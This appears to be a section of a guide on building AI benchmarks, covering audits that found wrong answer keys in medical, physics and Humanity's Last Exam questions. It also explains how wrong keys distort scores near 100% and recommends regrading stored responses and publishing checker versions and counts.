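Reviewing every reference answer takes a lot of work, so a builder can start with the questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested this on medical questions. On 94 questions, all twelve models failed and at least eight gave the same alternative answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these questions without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend the published answers. They rejected 59 of the 94 published answers.

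The reviewers also examined other questions and rejected 125 answer keys in all. Removing the questions with rejected keys raised every model's score by two or three points and changed the ranking only by separating two tied models. The audit relied on AI, which might share the tested models' misconceptions, so clinicians still need to review the rejected keys.

*Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university problems, has an agent finish its solution before the reference answer is released, so that the answer doesn't influence the solution. A separate auditor then compares the two.

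Reviewing only the questions that models fail misses wrong answer keys that happen to match a model's answer, so correcting the keys will raise scores more often than it lowers them. The builder should also re-solve a random sample of the questions that models passed.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

Some of the most extensive audits concern *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 difficult questions collected from experts in many subjects. FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for research, judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, later did its own check and found an error rate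 of 18%.

Physics had similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers to 16 of 99 questions. Other questions had several reasonable answers. The answer to one about metal fatigue depended on the maximum number of cycles, which engineers set at either one million or ten million.

Benchmarks of very hard questions are especially prone to wrong keys if their builders keep only the questions that models fail. Suppose 3% of the submitted questions have wrong keys, which models never match, and models correctly answer 90% of the rest. Of every 1,000 questions, the builder keeps all 30 with wrong keys and 97 with correct ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 24%.

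Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam, approving 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. These figures don't give the share of wrong keys, because some repairs changed only the worked solution, which the checker never uses.

| Model | Original exam (%) | Revised exam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 |
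| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 |

The ranking of these models stayed the same, but Gemini's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. The reviewers used models' answers as evidence when they checked and repaired questions, so some revised answer keys may favour answers that models tend to give.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review the 98 exam questions in physics that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists attributed 86 failures to the question or its answer key, four to the checker and eight to the model. With the flawed questions removed and new answers marked, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

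Much of this rise would have occurred even if the new marking had changed nothing. The researchers removed only questions that the model failed in a separate run, which was almost certain to raise its score. The model's original score was equivalent to about 95.5 right answers out of 202, and the same number out of the remaining 116 would be 82%.

Their results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of materials, are more convincing. The physicists reviewed every problem, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same checker. Since only one problem was removed, most of this rise must come from the repairs.

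#### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. The physicists supplied the reference solutions, and the researchers converted the answers to numbers so that marking didn't need a model judge.

GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly when it could search the web. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. The only problem it failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution relied on a loose reading of the question.

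After the final runs, the researchers also found that two prompts did not fully specify which conventions to use. They changed the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen. This was fair to those agents, but a future agent could choose another reasonable convention and fail.

#### Why wrong keys matter more near 100%

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and models never match them. A model that can solve 60% of the questions will score 58.2%, and questions with wrong keys will make up about 7% of its failures. A model that can solve 99% will score 96.0%, and those questions will make up about 76% of its failures.

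Wrong keys also make progress look smaller. If a model improves from solving 98% of the questions to 99%, it makes half as many mistakes, but its measured failure rate falls only from 4.9% to 4.0%. A model can't score above 97% on this benchmark by solving the questions correctly, so a higher score would suggest that it had memorised some of the wrong answers.

A wrong answer key can have a large effect on scores in a small benchmark. Each problem in TheoPhysEval is worth two percentage points, so a single wrong key would have lowered Astra's score from 98% to 96% and doubled its apparent error rate.

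### Rerunning the checker and publishing the results

After repairing a checker or an answer key, the builder should regrade the stored responses from earlier tests. For agents, this requires saving the final state of the database or files as well as the reply. The builder should then read every response whose verdict changed, because a repair can introduce new mistakes.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports a rerun in which adding more accepted wordings to a checker changed 46 verdicts, all from wrong to right. Adding accepted answers can never turn a pass into a failure, so this doesn't prove that the old checker's only fault was being too strict. Each new wording could also let a wrong answer pass.

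The builder should publish the checker's exact version and settings with the score, along with the date of any changing reference answers and the version of any model judge. Counts are better than percentages alone for reporting error rates, because they show how large the sample was.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a test of a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these counts to correct their results for 65,704 pairs and calculate the margin of error. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found no acknowledgement of weaknesses in design or implementation for eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed.
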